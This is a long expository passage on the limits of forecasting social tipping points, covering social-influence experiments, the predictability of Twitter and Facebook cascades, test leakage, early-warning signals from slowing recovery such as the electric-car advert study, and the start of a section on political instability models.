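But correction can be slow. Suppose that 40% of new arrivals choose the less appealing option regardless of the count. If that option starts with a lead of 110 to 10, the lead disappears after 500 choices, but a lead of 1,100 to 100 takes 5,000 choices to disappear. Correction also requires new people, or people who are free to choose again. An alliance of 144 banks could dissolve long before enough decisions had been made to correct an early accident.

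Other evidence suggests that the effects of luck can last. Salganik and Watts found that inequality and unpredictability had largely levelled off by the end of their first two experiments, and did not expect very different results from longer ones. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* describes a simulation that extended the second experiment from about 2,500 listens to 100,000. Unpredictability fell only slightly with social influence, but fell to a small fraction of its earlier level without it. However, the simulation assumed that people would keep responding to popularity as the original visitors had.

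Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer a way to reconcile these results for choices between two options. Call the less appealing option A and the other B. Let d be the difference between the chances of choosing B and A when both are equally popular. Let M be the jump in the chance of choosing A when it moves from just behind to just ahead. A can keep a lead indefinitely if

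M > d

For example, suppose 45% of people choose A when the two are level, so d is 10 percentage points. If M is 20 points, 35% choose A when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. A narrow lead for A can then persist because most new arrivals choose A. Gelastopoulos and colleagues calculate that A has at least a 13% chance of keeping the lead in the long run. If M is only 5 points, fewer than half of new arrivals choose A even when it is just ahead, and a narrow lead soon disappears.

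They checked this condition against three experiments, including van de Rijt's and the one by Macy and colleagues. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and on 5 of the 26 where it was not. But they estimated M and d partly from the same worlds whose outcomes they were explaining, and some trials had only 100 participants, so a few of the upsets might not have lasted.

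The design of the opinion experiment also made M large. Macy and colleagues told participants only which party was ahead, so a one-point lead looked the same as a forty-point lead. They withheld the margin to keep each dissenting answer from weakening the signal. This resembles news coverage of polls that gives the leader but not the margin.

### Which option wins, and when a norm tips

None of these experiments measured when a norm tips. No song started as an established favourite for others to displace, and the researchers compared final market shares rather than the dates of any change. Macy and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, but their worlds differed in which party was more likely to say yes. They say they do not try to explain the time scale of opinion change in real historical settings.

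The same method could be used to study timing. Researchers would start several identical groups with the same norm, record when each one tipped, and average the time between tipping dates across pairs of groups. For the earlier population with a 5% chance of tipping each month, two groups would tip about 19 months apart on average, though both would be certain to tip eventually. In a very large population moving slowly through a bottleneck, the dates could be almost the same in every group. Knowing that the winning option is random isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

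Random behaviour by individuals can even make a yes-or-no outcome more predictable. This happened in the crowds that Macy and Evtushenko simulated, because the randomness made the result depend more on how strongly members wanted the change.

Andreoni and colleagues' experiment with blue and green is closer to a parallel-worlds test of a norm, because several societies played under the same rules. Under some rules all six societies had the same outcome, and under others they split evenly. Six is a small sample, though. Even if each society with the higher reward had only a 60% chance of changing, all six would change about one time in twenty.

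In nearly all parallel worlds, American banks might have left the banking alliance within months of Trump's victory, since they were responding to the same election. Even with similar timing, what replaced the alliance could have varied, because the possible replacements competed with one another, as the songs did, and the first few banks to back one might have determined which was chosen.

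## Predicting online cascades before and after they start

The MusicLab researchers had to build a website and recruit thousands of visitors to compare eight worlds. Twitter and Facebook already hold records of millions of posts, only a few of which spread widely, so researchers can test forecasts on them far more often than on norms or alliances. A viral post isn't strictly a social tipping point, because people soon stop sharing it, but these records let researchers measure how much forecasts improve if they wait until a cascade has started.

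### Before anyone has shared

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get, using only information available at the time of posting. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language sites, and counted retweets until the end of March. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

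They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in cascade size that a forecast explains. Predicting the average size for every tweet scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best type of model, which averages the predictions of several decision trees, gave these results:

| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| Content (site, subject, time of posting, past success of the same link) | below 0.05 |
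| Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| Also the average retweets of the author's last 200 tweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Once the model included how well an author's earlier tweets had done, adding the content of the new tweet, or whether it was on the author's usual subject, hardly improved the forecast. The author's past average alone predicted almost as well as all the information together, so the model was in effect predicting that people whose tweets had spread before would probably see them spread again.

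An R² of 0.48 is better than the roughly 0.34 that Bakshy and colleagues reached on Twitter in 2011, but it reduces the typical error by only 28% compared with always predicting the average. The 2011 forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that among tweets with the same predicted size, the average actual size was close to the prediction, though individual tweets could be far from it.

### Skill and luck

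The other half of the variation could come from poor models or from chance. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues treat success as the sum of skill and luck. Skill here means everything stable about a tweet and its author that affects success, including the size of the author's audience. If S is success and Q is skill, the share of variation that remains when a forecaster knows skill perfectly is

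F = (average variance of S among cases with the same Q) / (total variance of S) = 1 − R²

Suppose half of all tweets average 10 retweets and the other half average 30, and that tweets of each kind vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10. The total variance is 200. Half of it comes from the difference between the two kinds and half from luck, so F is 0.5. Even a forecaster who always knew which kind of tweet it was could not get an R² above 0.5.

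Nobody observes skill directly, so an R² of 0.48 shows only that luck accounts for at most 52% of the variation in those tweets. Martin and colleagues think much of the remainder is luck, because one crude measure predicted nearly as well as a long list of measures. This supports their view somewhat, but the list could have missed something important. For example, it didn't include what else was in the news that day.

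They therefore simulated a network of 7 million users about which they knew everything. They defined a product's quality as the average number of people each sharer passed it on to. They ran 8 billion cascades, 1,000 for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality. Differences between cascades with the same starting user and quality could only be due to luck.

When all products had the same quality, set to reproduce the average cascade size on Twitter, the highest possible R² was about 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when quality varied between products by just 15% around an average of 0.2, even though the forecaster still knew each product's quality exactly. The likely reason is that better products produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more.

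Errors in the forecaster's estimates of quality lowered the maximum predictive accuracy further. When average quality was 0.3, raising the typical error from 20% to 30% cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Few forecasters could measure the appeal of a tweet that accurately, let alone the appeal of a new norm.

These ceilings depend on the simulation, which used simple contagion, meaning one contact could be enough for transmission, and a network without realistic clusters of friends. They also depend on the use of R², which gives great weight to a few enormous cascades. The limit might be different for a forecaster who only wanted to pick out the most popular tweets.

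### After the first five shares

In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) started their forecasts later. They studied 150,572 public photos that people and organisations had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and that others had reshared at least five times. They used the first five reshares to predict whether each photo would reach ten.

They asked about doubling because most cascades are small. If the question had been whether a photo would reach 1,000 reshares, a forecaster could have been right almost every time by saying no. They wanted a question on which guessing would be right half the time, so they asked whether a cascade that had reached k reshares would pass the median final size of all cascades that had got that far. Cascade sizes on Facebook roughly follow a power law with an exponent α of about 2. Among cascades that reach k, the share that goes on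 to reach at least s is then

(k/s)^(α − 1) ≈ k/s

This equals one half when s = 2k, so the median cascade doubles. That factor depends on the exponent. Near the lower edge of Watts's cascade window, where the number of cascades reaching size s falls in proportion to 1/√s, the median cascade would quadruple.

| What the model knew after five reshares | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
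| Timing of the reshares | 78.0% |
| Who had reshared the photo | 73.0% |
| Pattern of ties between them | 67.1% |
| Who had posted the photo | 63.7% |
| Content of the photo and its caption | 55.8% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |

The speed of resharing was the best predictor. Predictions based only on the resharing rate in the second half of the observed period were right 73% of the time. Cascades that began on the pages of companies, celebrities and other public entities were easier to predict (over 80% correct) than those that began with ordinary users (just under 70%), perhaps because a few large hubs did most of the spreading.

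Accuracy also rose as Cheng and colleagues observed more of each cascade. They could predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 more accurately than whether one with five would reach ten, even though that meant predicting further ahead. Among photos that all reached at least 100 reshares, each additional reshare observed improved the forecast by about the same amount. But the first few reshares were less useful for ranking photos that all became very popular.

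Success at this task doesn't require much understanding of why things become popular. In a similar test, Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, used an item's first few adopters to predict whether it would finish in the more popular half. Most of the predictive power came from how quickly those adopters arrived. Other features of the adopters and their networks were associated with more popularity in some domains and less in others. Shulman and colleagues consider the usual form of the test too easy and too sensitive to speed. If they are right, a forecaster who has studied photos may have learned little that applies elsewhere except that speed matters.

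### One photo, many outcomes

Cheng and colleagues also examined how their successful predictions could be consistent with MusicLab, where the same song did well in one world and badly in another. They found 983 photos that different people had uploaded many times, creating 38,073 separate cascades. Copies of the same photo had very unequal success, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79. They then drew ten cascades of each photo and tried to predict from how each one began which would become the largest. They were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

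Cascades can therefore vary widely and still be predictable once they have started. A forecaster who knows only the photo can't tell which of ten copies will spread most, but the early reshares show which copy has reached receptive people. Social influence makes outcomes harder to predict beforehand, but it can make them easier to predict very early in the process, according to a reanalysis of the MusicLab data by Colbaugh and colleagues that Ormerod and Evans mention. In Macy and colleagues' opinion experiment, the first ten answers were also a better guide to the outcome when influence was strong.

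The ten copies did not repeat the same post under identical conditions, though. Different people posted them at different times and to audiences of different sizes, all of which a forecaster could have known in advance. When a photo had at least ten copies, for example, the most successful one was twice as likely to be among the first fifth uploaded as among the last fifth.

### The size of the gap

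On the Facebook data, prediction accuracy rises from 55.8% using the photo's content alone to 79.5% using everything known after five reshares. This difference of about 24 percentage points overstates the advantage of waiting, because a forecaster would also know beforehand who was posting the photo. Predictions using information about the poster were 63.7% accurate, but that information included how many people had seen the photo by the fifth reshare, which nobody could know in advance. The gain from waiting is probably closer to 15 to 20 points.

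In another way, the comparison understates the gap, because every photo in the sample had already attracted five reshares. Even the forecasts from content alone therefore did not cover whether a photo would take off at all. Taking off is uncommon, since fewer than 3% of cascades in Martin and colleagues' Twitter data reached ten retweeters. A similar narrowing of the comparison group made further exits from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance easier to predict in January 2025.

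The Twitter and Facebook results also can't be compared directly, because one is an R² of 0.48 for the exact size of a cascade and the other is 79.5% accuracy on a yes-or-no question. A forecast could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Whether, how large and when

Neither study tried to predict when anything would happen, but *Do Cascades Recur?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2016) did, for image memes (pictures with text on them). Among the most popular memes on Facebook in 2014, 59% had more than one burst of popularity, often with weeks of little activity in between. The researchers made three predictions using only data from the first burst.

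They scored these by the AUC, which measures discrimination as the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case where the event happens than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the meme would have a second burst | 0.89 |
| Whether the second burst would be relatively large or small | 0.78 |
| Whether the wait would be longer or shorter than 14 days (the median) | 0.58 |

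The forecasts of timing were correct 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The question was also relatively easy, because it had only two possible answers and covered only memes that did come back.

Timing may have been harder to predict than recurrence partly because memes often returned when someone uploaded a new copy. Signs that many copies were already circulating helped predict whether a meme would return, but the first burst contained little information about when the next successful copy would appear. When the researchers followed individual copies, which could return only if people reshared an existing post, the AUC for timing rose to 0.68. They suggest that the timing of these returns may be more predictable because the second burst has to continue the first. Memes that return through new copies are more like a susceptible population that needs a random trigger.

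Memes with a moderately large first burst of popularity were the most likely to surge again. Those with the largest first bursts returned less often, apparently because they had already reached most of the people who might have shared them later.

### Tests that let the future in

Researchers have since built many models that are more elaborate, but they have often tested them using information a real forecaster would not have, a problem computer scientists call leakage. For example, they may collect a month of cascades, set some aside at random for testing and train a model on the rest. The training data then include cascades from the final week, so the model can learn which users and topics were popular that week before it predicts other cascades from the same week.

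*From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared this random method with a time-ordered one for seven models and four datasets. The time-ordered test divided the record into consecutive periods and tested each model on later periods than those it had learned from. The largest difference was in data on citations of physics papers. All seven models had higher errors under the time-ordered test, by 38% to 151%. CasFlow, the model with the 151% increase, fell from first place to fifth, and Peng and colleagues' own model took first place.

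The social media results are much less worrying. On Twitter, six of the seven models had slightly lower errors in the time-ordered test than in the random one, as did four of the seven on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. The same model came first under both methods on both sites, though some of the lower places changed. So random tests can make a model look much more accurate than it is, but they don't always.

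The two tests also involve somewhat different prediction tasks, so leakage may not explain the whole 151%. In the random test, a model receives the beginning of each cascade and predicts what follows. In the time-ordered test, it receives data from one calendar period, which may fall in the middle of a cascade, and predicts what happens in the next period. For the citation data, each period lasted five years.

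A time-ordered test is still the better guide to how a forecast will do in practice, partly because populations change quickly. On average, only 16% of the Twitter users active in either of two consecutive two-day periods were active in both. Martin and colleagues used a time-ordered test on Twitter. The 2014 Facebook study used repeated random splits, so its 79.5% accuracy may be somewhat too high, although the speed of the first five reshares probably changes less over time than the identity of popular users does.

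### Predictors that use language models

Some recent methods add a large language model. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) uses one to predict the popularity of hashtags. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an assessment of each post's prospects, based on the author, the content, the time of posting and the first people to share it. They combine this assessment with images and statistics on the early spread in a table, then give the table to a different kind of model trained on millions of artificial tables.

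Zhu and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones on two datasets. They also argue that most of the useful information is in the structured data on who shared what and when, which language models process poorly. Their method uses the beginning of each cascade to predict how many more shares will follow, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict a cascade before it starts.

Cascades among AI agents are an exception because they can be predicted before they start. Once Baumann and Starnini had measured a single agent's responses, they could predict how a post would spread through any network of such agents without questioning the agents again. But nobody can measure a Twitter user's responses in the same way.

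### From posts to norms and coalitions

The best predictor of a cascade on Twitter before it started was the average success of the author's last 200 tweets. Norm campaigns and coalitions rarely have a record nearly that long. If stable differences between authors account for 48% of the variation in success and the rest is luck, an average over 200 earlier tweets would explain almost all of that 48%, but two earlier tweets would explain only about 31% of the variation and a single one 23%. A coalition's organisers may have made one or two earlier attempts, usually with different members and in different political conditions, so their record would probably explain even less.

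Having few cases also makes it hard to tell whether a method works. If a rule were right about 16 of 20 coalitions, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The Facebook study had enough photos to narrow such a range to a fraction of a percentage point. With only 20 cases, a researcher could also easily find a rule that fits the past by accident, especially after trying dozens of possible signs.

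Speed is the most promising sign to borrow, because a forecaster can calculate it from a handful of dated events. Six large American banks left the banking alliance within about a month, which was a good reason to expect more exits. But Facebook recorded the time of every reshare and usually the person it came through, whereas a bank may announce its exit weeks after its board decided to leave, and the date doesn't show whether the board was reacting to another bank or to an election. If most of the early exits were responses to American politics, their speed was a better predictor of exits by other American banks than by European ones.

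The doubling rule is harder to apply to the alliance. After six exits, it would have given even odds that the total would reach 12. But the rule comes from a site with so many users that a photo almost never runs out of people who could share it, whereas the alliance had 144 members. Runs of exits may also behave like cascades near the upper edge of Watts's window, where nearly all stop immediately and the few that continue spread through the whole network. If so, the doubling rule would predict the typical outcome poorly. To find a better rule, a forecaster would need a list of many earlier runs of exits from alliances, including little-noticed ones that ended after two or three members left.

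## Early-warning signals from slowing recovery

An early-warning signal is a statistic, such as rising variance or autocorrelation, that may show that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances before it tips. Some systems slow in this way as they approach a tipping point, a tendency called critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) trace the idea from the physics of magnets to ecology in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. Early-warning signals seem to avoid the need for a list of earlier runs of exits, because they compare a system only with its own past.

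### Why recovery slows

Suppose public support for a norm usually stays near some level, and let x be its distance from that level. Random shocks of typical size s push x up or down, while the feedbacks that maintain the norm pull it back at a rate r:

change in x per month = −r × x + shocks

Without new shocks, a share exp(−r) of any disturbance remains after one month. That is 37% if r is 1.0 and 90% if r is 0.1. Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles an earlier one. For readings a time L apart, it is

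autocorrelation = exp(−r × L)

Variance measures how widely x fluctuates. Each month, recovery reduces the variance V by about 2r × V and new shocks add s², so the two balance when

V = s² / (2r)

As r falls towards zero, autocorrelation rises towards 1 and variance grows without limit.

Recovery also slows in Granovetter's crowd if people are free to stop. Near a stable equilibrium, a small deviation is multiplied each round by the slope of the threshold curve, so this slope is also the autocorrelation between rounds. When thresholds average 25%, the slope at the lower equilibrium is about 0.2 for a spread of 10 percentage points and 0.7 for a spread of 12. It reaches 1 at a spread of about 12.2, where the equilibrium disappears. An observer could therefore detect the approaching tipping point from rising autocorrelation, without asking people for their thresholds.

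Most of the slowing happens late in the approach to the tipping point. The equation for the bottleneck, dx/dt = e + x², has a stable equilibrium when e is negative, and the recovery rate there is r = 2√(−e). The distance to the tipping point, −e, is therefore proportional to r².

| Recovery rate r (per month) | Distance left | Autocorrelation after one month | Variance (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
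| 1.0 | 100% | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.82 | 5.0 |

If conditions move steadily from those in the first row to the tipping point over ten years, autocorrelation takes seven and a half years to reach 0.61. It reaches 0.82 less than five months before the tipping point.

### The usual procedure

Researchers usually look for these signals in four steps, which Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, and other reviews describe:

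1. Subtract a smoothed version of the series, so that a long-term trend doesn't look like slow recovery.
2. Calculate variance and autocorrelation within a window that moves through the remaining fluctuations, one reading at a time.
3. Test whether they rise, usually with Kendall's τ. This compares every pair of points and is 1 if the later point is always higher, −1 if it is always lower and 0 if there is no overall trend.
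4. Compare the result with surrogate data, which are artificial series with similar properties but no slowing. If 2% of them give a τ at least as high, the p-value is 0.02.

Neighbouring windows share almost all their readings, so one unusual month affects many of them and can produce a smooth trend by chance. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that trying many combinations of window and smoothing also increases the number of false positives.

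After a clear disturbance, researchers can instead time the recovery directly, but they need to know when the disturbance ended and what level counts as normal.

### An example with 36 monthly readings

Suppose a forecaster has 36 monthly readings from each of two three-year periods, and r fell from 1.0 in the first to 0.7 in the second. The population has covered half the distance to its tipping point, and the true autocorrelation has risen from 0.37 to 0.50. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n readings is about

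√((1 − ρ²) / n)

The standard error is about 0.15 for each period, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.2. The real increase of 0.13 is too small to distinguish from chance. For the increase to be twice its standard error, the forecaster would need about 390 readings from each period, which would take more than 32 years to collect. With 36 readings split into two halves, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3.

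The benefit of more frequent readings is limited by the number of separate disturbances and recoveries in the six years. Even with continuous measurement over both three-year periods, the standard error of the change in r would be about 0.3 per month, as large as the change itself.

Variance is no more reliable here. It rises by 43%, but with 36 readings per period, the sampling error is about as large as the rise. Shocks 20% larger would also raise variance by 44% without any slowing, so researchers usually check autocorrelation too.

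The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was less than four years old when the large American banks left, so it could have provided fewer than 48 monthly readings. Its membership would also have been an unsuitable measure, because banks that leave rarely return, so there is no recovery to time. A forecaster would have needed a measure that could rise and fall, such as the number of members criticising the rules each month.

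### Adverts for electric cars

The clearest attempt to apply these signals to a social change concerns British car buyers. *Changes detectable in other social data?*, part of the 2023 Global Tipping Points Report, examined what share of daily advert views on Auto Trader, a large car-selling website, went to electric cars from the start of 2018 to July 2023.

Interest in electric cars jumped after two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, and later after a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. Across these five events, the time interest took to fall three-quarters of the way back to its earlier level grew about sixfold. The report concluded that a tipping point was approaching, after which electric cars might rapidly gain most of the views.

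In the full study, *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market* (2025), Boulton, Buxton and Lenton are more cautious. They measure the increase from the second event instead of the first, and do not claim that a trend over five events is statistically significant. Using two-year windows, they also found rising autocorrelation (τ = 0.76, p = 0.016) and rising variance (τ = 0.89, p < 0.001).

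Something other than slowing recovery could explain these results. The bans were about ten and fifteen years away, whereas the fuel problems affected drivers immediately. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike allows for such differences. That method adjusts for the size of a disturbance but not its duration. If petrol stays expensive for weeks, people may keep looking at electric cars for weeks even if r has not changed.

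Market growth could also have affected both the variance and the autocorrelation. If daily fluctuations grow in proportion to the share of views, doubling the share quadruples the variance, and subtracting the trend doesn't remove this effect. The number of electric cars on sale rose too, which may have averaged out some random noise and so raised the autocorrelation.

The p-values depend on the surrogate data, which Boulton and colleagues made by shuffling the days into random order. In the published review of the paper, the referee Lennart Baumgärtner objected that a single spike affects every window containing it and that shuffling might not be an adequate test. Boulton and colleagues replied that they had shuffled the days to destroy the memory in the series, and that the results held for other window lengths and smoothing settings. This only partly answers the objection, because shuffling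 scatters the days of a long spike across the whole series, so the surrogates can't show how much one long spike raises autocorrelation. The data also cover fewer than three separate two-year windows.

A second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict an electric-dominated market from so few episodes.

The study comes closest to giving a lead time for cars priced at £10,000–15,000 and £15,000–20,000. Electric cars' share of views in these price bands began to rise sharply in December 2022, and the signals had been strengthening since about mid-2021, some 18 months earlier. However, Boulton and colleagues chose these bands because they appeared to have tipped, then looked for signals in the earlier data. The signals also rose in most other bands up to about £60,000, though in individual bands they were mostly not statistically significant. To count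 how many of these were false alarms, one would first have to decide how long to wait for each band to tip.

Boulton and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the rise in views. Sales of new electric cars jumped in 2020, and many were on three-year leases. These cars began to reach the second-hand market in March 2023, which pushed prices down. Views started rising a few months earlier, so the leases may not explain the whole rise. Still, a forecaster who knew the 2020 sales figures and the length of a lease could have predicted roughly when cheaper electric cars would arrive, without any early-warning signal.

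A successor study of new-car markets, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, concluded that Europe and China had already passed the tipping point, according to newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026). CIR Magazine's *Europe and China hit 'tipping point' in shift to EVs* reports that the world's fleet of electric and hybrid vehicles doubled every eighteen months between 2016 and 2023, and that combustion-car sales had been falling since about 2019. The researchers also found signs of weakening resilience in the combustion-car market.

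This diagnoses a change already under way, so it provides no lead time. By 2023, the sales figures alone showed which way the market was moving. The study's more useful forecast is that the change will not reverse. The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* also includes a forecast from one of the study's authors. He expects oil demand to peak before 2030 or soon after on the current path.

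### Markets, social media and opinion

Dakos and colleagues found 229 studies that had looked for early-warning signals in real data. About 27 of them (12%) were in the social sciences, divided between finance and changes in areas such as politics, behaviour and transport. Across all fields, 68% of the studies reported success and only 3% reported failure, none of them in the social sciences. Most of the rest reported mixed results.

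This record is less impressive than it looks, as Dakos and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the studies examined already-known tipping points, and journals favour positive results. The review also classified studies by whether they found a signal, without comparing lead times or false-alarm rates. Measuring the false-alarm rate for stock-market crashes, for example, would require running the same test on many periods without a crash.

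Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) cites three studies that looked for early-warning signals before economic shocks, with varying success, and another that used social media to look for them before shifts in online discussion. Even a signal that correctly precedes an event may be useless if everyone already knows the date. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of rising autocorrelation in tweets before a holiday. People mention the holiday a little more each day, so each day's total resembles the previous one.

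Researchers often have too few data on opinions and protest to test for slowing recovery, because surveys and interviews are expensive and seldom repeated often enough. The results reported for food crises are more promising, but they used satellite measurements of soil moisture, taken every three and a half days, rather than data on people's behaviour. Public behaviour may also show little before a revolution if people hide their views, as Kuran described in eastern Europe.

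### Tipping without a warning

A random shock can tip a population even if its recovery rate has not changed, as in the earlier example of a 5% chance of tipping each month. Rietkerk and colleagues say early-warning signals cannot anticipate this kind of tipping, and the signals may also fail near the upper edge of Watts's cascade window.

Random shocks and slow changes often combine to cause tipping. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024) think this is true of many social tipping points, in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*. As a population's resilience declines, smaller shocks become enough to tip it, so Dakos and colleagues expect some signals to reveal the growing risk. Those signals would have given little warning if the American election was a large enough shock to break up a banking alliance that recovered well from smaller ones.

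A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust. Rietkerk and colleagues say this kind of tipping gives no early warning, whereas Dakos and colleagues cite work suggesting it could. Either way, a change that took three months would barely show up in a two-year window. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden worldwide ban on selling combustion cars might leave no time for a signal to appear.

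Some systems recover faster as they approach tipping. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which the range of disturbances that a system can survive shrinks, while its recovery from disturbances within that range speeds up. Variance and autocorrelation then fall. A government might show this pattern if it suppresses small protests ever more quickly but is losing its ability to handle a large one. A forecaster would then wrongly conclude that it was becoming safer.

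### Warnings without a tipping point

Recovery can also slow when no tipping point exists. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated Atlantic currents with a simple model, once with strong feedback and once with weak. As more fresh water entered the ocean, the first version tipped, while the second changed smoothly and reversibly. Autocorrelation, variance and a direct estimate of recovery rose significantly in both. Similarly, an alliance whose loop gain rose from 0.5 to 0.9 would recover more slowly without having tipped.

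Changes in measurement can produce a false signal by raising autocorrelation when recovery hasn't slowed. Suppose true public support varies by about 2 percentage points around its average, with an autocorrelation of 0.7 from one month to the next. If each monthly poll has a sampling error of 2 points, which is typical for about 600 respondents, the polls will show an autocorrelation of 0.35. If the pollster then increases the sample to about 2,500, the sampling error halves and the autocorrelation in the polls rises to 0.56.

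In this example, variance falls while autocorrelation rises. Dakos and colleagues recommend checking whether the two move in opposite directions, which can reveal such a change in measurement. But the check isn't enough when something else raises variance, as growth may have done in the car data. Dakos and colleagues also suggest calculating the same statistics for outside causes. If petrol prices had become more autocorrelated, interest in electric cars might have followed them.

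A single large event can create false signals too. Rietkerk and colleagues analysed a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which included a huge volcanic eruption in 1257. When they tested each location separately, autocorrelation rose significantly across 20% of the Earth's surface and variance across 24%. When they allowed for the similarity between neighbouring locations, the results were no longer significant overall. Anyone who tests many related towns, hashtags or price bands needs a similar correction.

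The usual theory may also be wrong for populations made up of very different groups. *Reconciling global tipping point theories* (Dearing, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compares ecosystems with magnets. A magnet with a single magnetic region resists an outside field until it suddenly reverses, but one with many regions changes one region at a time. Dearing and colleagues think most ecosystems, and most systems that combine people and nature, may resemble the second kind. They also cite evidence that clear early-warning signals are the exception in real ecosystems. Magnets are a loose analogy for people, but a country whose communities abandon a norm one by one may have no single national tipping point to detect.

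### From a signal to a probability

A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 98% chance of tipping. It means that only 2% of the surrogate series would produce such a strong trend by chance. A forecaster also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears before tipping than when no tipping follows:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

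Rietkerk and colleagues use their Atlantic model to show that a statistically significant warning signal can be evidence against tipping. In their hypothetical example, experts have put the chance of an approaching tipping point at one in three, and an upward trend of τ = 0.3 then appears, which would be significant in the usual test. This trend is about five times as likely in the version of the model without a tipping point (a likelihood ratio of 0.19), so observing it should lower the probability of tipping from 33% to about 9%.

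Even a more informative signal may give mostly false alarms when tipping is rare. Suppose 4% of alliances break up each year, and the signal appears in 70% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, and an alliance with the signal has about a 13% chance of breaking up. That is about three times the base rate, but about seven out of eight alarms are still false.

Estimating that 20% would require data on many alliances that survived. A forecaster who uses early-warning signals therefore still needs a list of comparable cases, unless they have a model good enough to replace it.

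### Forecasting a period, and cascades between systems

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) test a more precise claim, that a system will tip within a stated period. Near an ordinary tipping point, r² falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily. They extend this line to the end of the period and predict tipping if it ends below a chosen cut-off. They then measure how well this prediction separates simulated systems that tip from those that don't.

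The method can work well when conditions move steadily towards the tipping point. It can fail if the pressure later eases, if the system is still too far from tipping for the straight line to apply, or if a different part of the system becomes the slowest to recover. A good fit to past data doesn't rule out any of these problems.

Ashwin and colleagues also studied what happens when a slow system affects a faster one. When the slow system tips, conditions for the fast one start changing much faster. If the fast system tips during that change, any warning usually lasts only about as long as the slow system takes to tip, and sometimes there is no useful warning. If national politics is the slow system and an industry alliance the fast one, years of gradual political change might give only a few months' warning that the alliance will collapse. The study used simulated equations and did not test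 this on social data.

Machine learning may detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe neural networks that learn from simulated tipping points. For social systems, it is difficult to choose what to simulate. If real shocks or feedbacks differ from those in the training data, a network that performs well on simulations may still fail on a protest movement. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) proposes a method that needs less information. But variance depends on both s and r, so forecasting from variance alone requires an assumption about how the shocks behave.

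### Measuring resilience instead of predicting a date

Defenders of early-warning signals reply that many of these criticisms are based on excessive expectations. Dakos and colleagues value the signals partly as a way to compare similar ecosystems and decide which need attention first, without estimating how close any of them is to a threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes treat the signals as evidence that resilience is changing, but not of when a change will happen, how large it will be or what form it will take. Boulton and colleagues see lower resilience in the combustion-car market as an opportunity, because policy might then have a larger effect.

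This is a reasonable use for the signals, and it matches the first of the forecaster's five claims, that a population is susceptible. But Ashwin and colleagues point out that giving up all prediction would largely defeat the purpose of an early warning. A claim about resilience should at least predict which of several similar populations are more likely to tip. Researchers could test this by ranking many towns, markets or alliances by how quickly they recover from the same kind of disturbance, publishing the ranking, and checking several years later whether the slowest have tipped more often.

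## How well models and experts forecast political upheaval and social change

For decades, political scientists have ranked countries by their risk of civil war or state collapse, then waited to see where it happens. Governments relied instead on experts' judgement for most of the postwar period. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) attributes the move towards statistical models to those experts' failure to predict major events.

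### How an onset model works

An onset model estimates the hazard that instability will begin in a country that is currently stable. Researchers start with a table in which each row is one country in one month, or in one year if their data change slowly. The row lists the values of predictors at that time, such as the type of government, and shows whether instability began a fixed interval later (the lead time). Researchers leave out countries already in conflict because instability has already begun there.

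A common choice is logistic regression, which adds up the predictors to give the logarithm of the odds:

log(h / (1 − h)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard, each x is a predictor and each b is a weight estimated from past cases. A given change in a predictor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Multiplying the odds by 37, for example, raises a hazard of 0.2% to about 7%. To test the model, researchers estimate the weights from earlier years and see how well it ranks countries in later ones.

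### The Political Instability Task Force

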